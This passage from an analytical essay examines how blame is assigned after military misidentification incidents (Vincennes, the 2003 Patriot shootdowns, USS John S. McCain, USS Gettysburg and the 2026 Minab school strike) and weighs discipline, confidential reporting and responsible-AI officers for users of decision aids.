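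If 12 lieutenants take part and nine fire, the true share of lieutenants who would have fired could be anywhere from about 43 to 95 per cent. That range is wide, but it still makes it hard to call her unusually careless. The result would show what lieutenants normally do, but not that they are right, because all of them may have learned the same bad habit.

Hindsight can also hide carelessness. If the aircraft had been a bomber, nobody would have opened the record showing that a lieutenant accepted the label after three seconds.

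### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down about seven minutes later, killing all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official investigation had the ship's data tapes, which showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial route and sending a civilian transponder code. Sailors in the ship's combat centre, including petty officers, had reported a military code and an aircraft descending towards them. One petty officer had read a military code on his equipment, possibly from another aircraft still on the ground at Bandar Abbas. An officer called out that the contact might be a commercial airliner, and the captain raised a hand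 to acknowledge him. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat.

Accounts differ on the role of the ship's combat system, Aegis. Kahn and colleagues write that it correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification, which would make the shootdown a case of algorithm aversion. But Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of Fogarty's findings that Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type, so the crew had to do so. On the official account, the system held correct data but gave the crew no recommendation to reject. Its large displays also did not show altitude, so a sailor had to read the numbers elsewhere and compare them over time.

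Fogarty thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led crew members to distort the data without realising it. In a 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Kristen Dotterway examined another possible cause, a mix-up over track numbers. The airliner's track number had changed during the encounter, and the system had given its old number to a distant American aircraft that was descending. A sailor who typed the old number would have read out that aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's. Investigators can test such an explanation only if the record includes what each person typed as well as the radar data.

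The Navy punished nobody. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci rejected a proposed letter of censure for the lieutenant commander who coordinated the ship's air defence.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The British Tornado shot down in March 2003 is closer to the lieutenant's case because the machine supplied the wrong label. The Patriot battery's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it heading for the battery. The crew queried the aircraft's transponder and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the officer in charge was a second lieutenant fresh from training.

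The British board of inquiry blamed several conditions that the Patriot crew did not control. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad and did not reflect the missiles Iraq was likely to have. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a neighbouring battery to relay information. Their training had concentrated on generic threats instead of false alarms. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed without warning the aircraft's crew. The board also thought that the software would probably have changed the label as the aircraft turned if the Patriot crew had waited, but a crew who believed that a missile was about to hit them had little reason to wait.

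Ten days later, Patriot operators mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and killed its pilot. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and found that the system was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Some 41,000 allied sorties and 60 Patriot units created millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very low error rate was likely to get someone killed. The published summaries of these inquiries report no punishment at any rank.

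### USS John S. McCain, 2017

The destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore on 21 August 2017, and ten sailors died. The ship's touchscreens controlled the rudder and engines and gave no recommendations, but the accident shows how a confusing display can mislead junior operators. The captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and manage the engines at once, and ordered the crew to move engine control to the next console. They accidentally moved the steering as well. The helmsman reported that he had lost steering, although it was working from the console beside him.

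The rudder had returned to the centre during the transfer, and the ship began to turn left. When the crew tried to slow down, they slowed only the left propeller, because nobody had linked the two engine controls on the screen. This made the turn sharper. The ship hit the tanker about three minutes after the helmsman's report.

The Navy's investigation found that the watch did not know how to transfer steering properly, and that people responsible for training them did not understand the system well enough either. Some members of the watch had come from another ship with different controls. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates accidents to prevent more of them, went further. It named the Navy's poor oversight as the probable cause and found that the touchscreen design made the crew's errors more likely. The steering had been in a backup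 mode that let one console take control without the helmsman's agreement. In 2019 the Navy announced that it would put physical throttles back on such ships.

Punishment reached higher ranks than in the earlier cases. The captain, a commander by rank, and a chief petty officer responsible for training both pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. The Navy announced lesser punishments for four members of the crew. It also removed the vice admiral in charge of the Seventh Fleet after this and other accidents in the fleet.

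### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Late on 21 December 2024, Greenwich time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile hit a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second narrowly missed another jet. According to Air Force Times (2025), an investigation found that the ship had also targeted a third jet without firing on it.

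The two jets the ship fired at were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly", and someone had misidentified at least one as an enemy cruise missile. Link 16, the network that shares positions between ships and aircraft, had been down for about three hours that evening. The equipment that queries friendly transponders had a fault, and people aboard believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed. The Washington Times (2025) adds that the watch had just changed and the new operators did not know about the fault.

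According to Task & Purpose, investigators concluded that watch-standers across the carrier's group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". They blamed a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), also cites a lack of joint training and cohesion within the group. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* notes that the cruiser directing air defence had rejoined the group only three days before the incident.

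The finding about information deserves some caution, because "sufficient information" across a group of ships may mean one fact on one ship and another in the memory of a sailor who has just gone to bed. A new operator who sees an unknown contact cannot speak up about a fault that nobody mentioned at the handover. But the delay after the first warning is hard to dismiss as a problem visible only in hindsight. After a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", the officer in charge of the group's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

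It is unclear who was punished. Air Force Times reports that the Navy relieved the ship's captain in January 2025, while The Washington Times says he left after a standard two-year tour. The Navy says it took appropriate action but has blacked out the details. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the group's accumulated risk. Some of the aircrew's accounts appeared on social media. Investigators found that aircrew were upset because nobody seemed to be accountable or fixing the problem.

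### What the four cases can teach about newer aids

The first three accidents predate machine-learning decision aids. Published accounts of the fourth describe faults in radar, transponder and data-link equipment and mention no machine-learning aid. All four accidents are still useful evidence of how people respond to a wrong label, a misread track or a fault that the previous shift forgot to mention.

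Earlier inquiries are a weaker guide to finding the cause inside the software. The British board could read Patriot's criteria and see that they were too broad, but a trained classifier has no written rule to read. Investigators would have to run the same version of the model on the stored inputs, changing one input at a time. If adding a transponder reply changed the output from "hostile" to "friendly", they would learn how heavily the model relied on the absence of a reply. They cannot do this if the developer has replaced the model and kept no copy of the old version.

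The cases also do not show that the most junior person usually takes the blame. No court is known to have convicted the person at the console in any of them. But there are only four cases, all of them famous, some of the findings are secret, and a poor annual report can end a junior operator's career without appearing in any investigation.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab. Counts of the dead range from 156 to at least 175, most of them children. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) reports that President Trump at one point blamed Iran without evidence, and that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry later found the United States responsible.

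It is still unclear whether AI contributed to the Iran school strike. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that the early speculation about AI had been wrong. In mid-September, Arab News noted that the United States had not disclosed whether it used AI in the strike. A month later, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* carried a Bloomberg report that Pentagon investigators had found flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an over-reliance on AI.

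The Decoder describes a Los Angeles Times account that places the failure earlier. An intelligence analyst had noted changes at the site years before, but the strike planners missed the note, and the systems involved did not exchange data. These accounts could all be partly true. A reviewer might have trusted software that used an old database a person had failed to correct. But "over-reliance on AI" could also mean that a commander skipped a check to save time, and it is unclear from the published reports who relied on what.

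Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 and one on misidentified people in 2021. The comparison is evidence against the idea that such errors began with Maven, but it does not rule out that software made the Minab error more likely.

The full findings were still unpublished on 26 November, according to O'Connor. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* says that investigators had interviewed service members involved, but the service members' ranks and what their screens showed are not public. Officials told Bloomberg that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months, while a Pentagon spokesman called it ongoing. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to send the House Armed Services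 Committee the final report within 30 days of its completion, but this requirement would have no effect until the Pentagon called the report complete.

A good decision record could settle much of this by showing whether the software proposed the site, how old the image on the reviewer's screen was, and whether the reviewer could open the analyst's note with one click or had no access to the system that held it.

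### Discipline, confidential reports and responsible-AI officers

Armed forces can learn from mistakes in several ways, which can interfere with one another. Discipline deals with one person's fault. It can deter carelessness, and it gives bereaved families some assurance that somebody has answered for a death. But it also gives operators a reason to hide mistakes that did no harm. These are usually the most common mistakes, and armed forces can learn from them without anyone being hurt.

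American aviation took a different approach after an airliner hit a mountain near Washington in December 1974, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the airline whose plane crashed. In 1976 the aviation regulator and NASA set up a system in which pilots and controllers report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. The regulator waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

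A commander who adopts this approach should not treat a rise in reports as bad news. Amy Edmondson (1996) found that hospital units with better leadership reported more medication errors, probably because nurses there were less afraid to admit them.

Confidential reporting would work less well in air defence than in aviation, because the lieutenant may never learn that she rejected a correct label, while a pilot usually knows that she has nearly hit something. States also have to investigate suspected war crimes, so no promise of confidentiality can cover everything. American forces already conduct separate safety and legal investigations after serious accidents. Safety investigators can promise witnesses that nobody will use their statements to punish them, and legal investigators collect their own evidence. One drawback is that families often cannot read the safety findings.

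CSET proposes a responsible-AI officer in each unit, modelled on the officers who run military safety programmes. This officer would document flaws in the aid and mistakes by its users, report them to a higher authority, and pass new information back to the unit. The main advantage is that combining reports from many units could reveal a pattern in small problems. If each of 20 batteries sees one broken transponder labelled "hostile" in a year, each may dismiss it as a fluke, but somebody with all 20 reports would not. CSET describes no trial of the proposal, however. An officer who also writes the lieutenant's annual report would hear about very few of her mistakes. Finding enough qualified people may also be difficult, since most posts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI division were empty in February.

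An inquiry that punishes nobody may still teach little about safety. An Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait on 1 March 2026. Associated Press' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* quotes an official who said that the Army's investigation looked for facts rather than wrongdoing and recommended no discipline. The Army concluded that it had made "every effort" to protect the soldiers. Associated Press' *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'* describes sworn statements in the same file from soldiers who had asked for a counter-drone system before the attack but never received one. One said the Army had told them that it was "not a priority" for the site. The readable parts of the nearly 400-page report contain no broader analysis, so the Army gave up the deterrent effect of discipline without gaining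 much of the learning that usually justifies giving it up.

### The inspector general on civilian harm

These methods work only if someone finds out what a strike hit. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan for preventing and responding to civilian harm, with 133 actions under 11 objectives, due by the end of September 2025. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, reported that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed four. It had also built a data system for civilian-harm cases, which was due to start operating in October 2025.

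Also in February 2025, the acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army proposed major changes to the programme. By April 2026 the defence secretary had still not announced a decision, but the department's components had ended funding for the data system, stopped holding meetings of the steering committee, and lost or reassigned many of the staff. The components had fully met none of the 11 objectives by the deadline. Even before the proposals, 15 components had trouble hiring qualified people, and the steering committee did not decide which offices were responsible for the actions until December 2024.

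The inspector general warned that the department "may not comply" with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires. The Pentagon's policy chief partly agreed with the recommendations but rejected the need for a plan to ensure compliance. Just Security goes further, saying the findings reveal violations of policy and law. A former head of harm assessments at the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre told The Intercept (2026) that the report was a "whitewash" that played down the damage.

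The loss of the data system matters to anyone who uses a decision aid, although the evaluation did not examine such tools. The Intercept reports that, on the day the evaluation came out, the commander of the war in Iran said American forces had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. Without corroboration, a tester cannot tell which approved targets were wrong. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards. He added that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features that prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them.

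### Questions to ask before judging the operator

An investigator who begins by asking why the operator pressed "accept" is already treating her as the suspect. The questions below therefore start with the design of the aid and the orders the operator was given. The investigator should ask all of them, because a badly designed screen does not excuse an operator who never looked at it.

1. What information would have shown that the recommendation was wrong, and where was it at the time?
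2. Who decided whether it would reach the operator's screen, and what reason did they record?
3. If it was on the screen, do people who don't know the result notice it in the time she had?
4. Had anyone tested the aid in these conditions, and who received the results?
5. Had the model, its settings or its data feeds changed since the operator last trained on it?
6. Did the orders require checks that she had the time, access and authority to make?
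7. Who set the number of decisions per shift, the threshold for action and the rule for firing alone?
8. Could she refuse or refer the recommendation, and what had happened to the last person who did?
9. What did the previous shift tell her about faults in the equipment?
10. What would trained people of her rank have done with the same screen, orders and time?
11. What did she do, and did she neglect a duty that she could have carried out?
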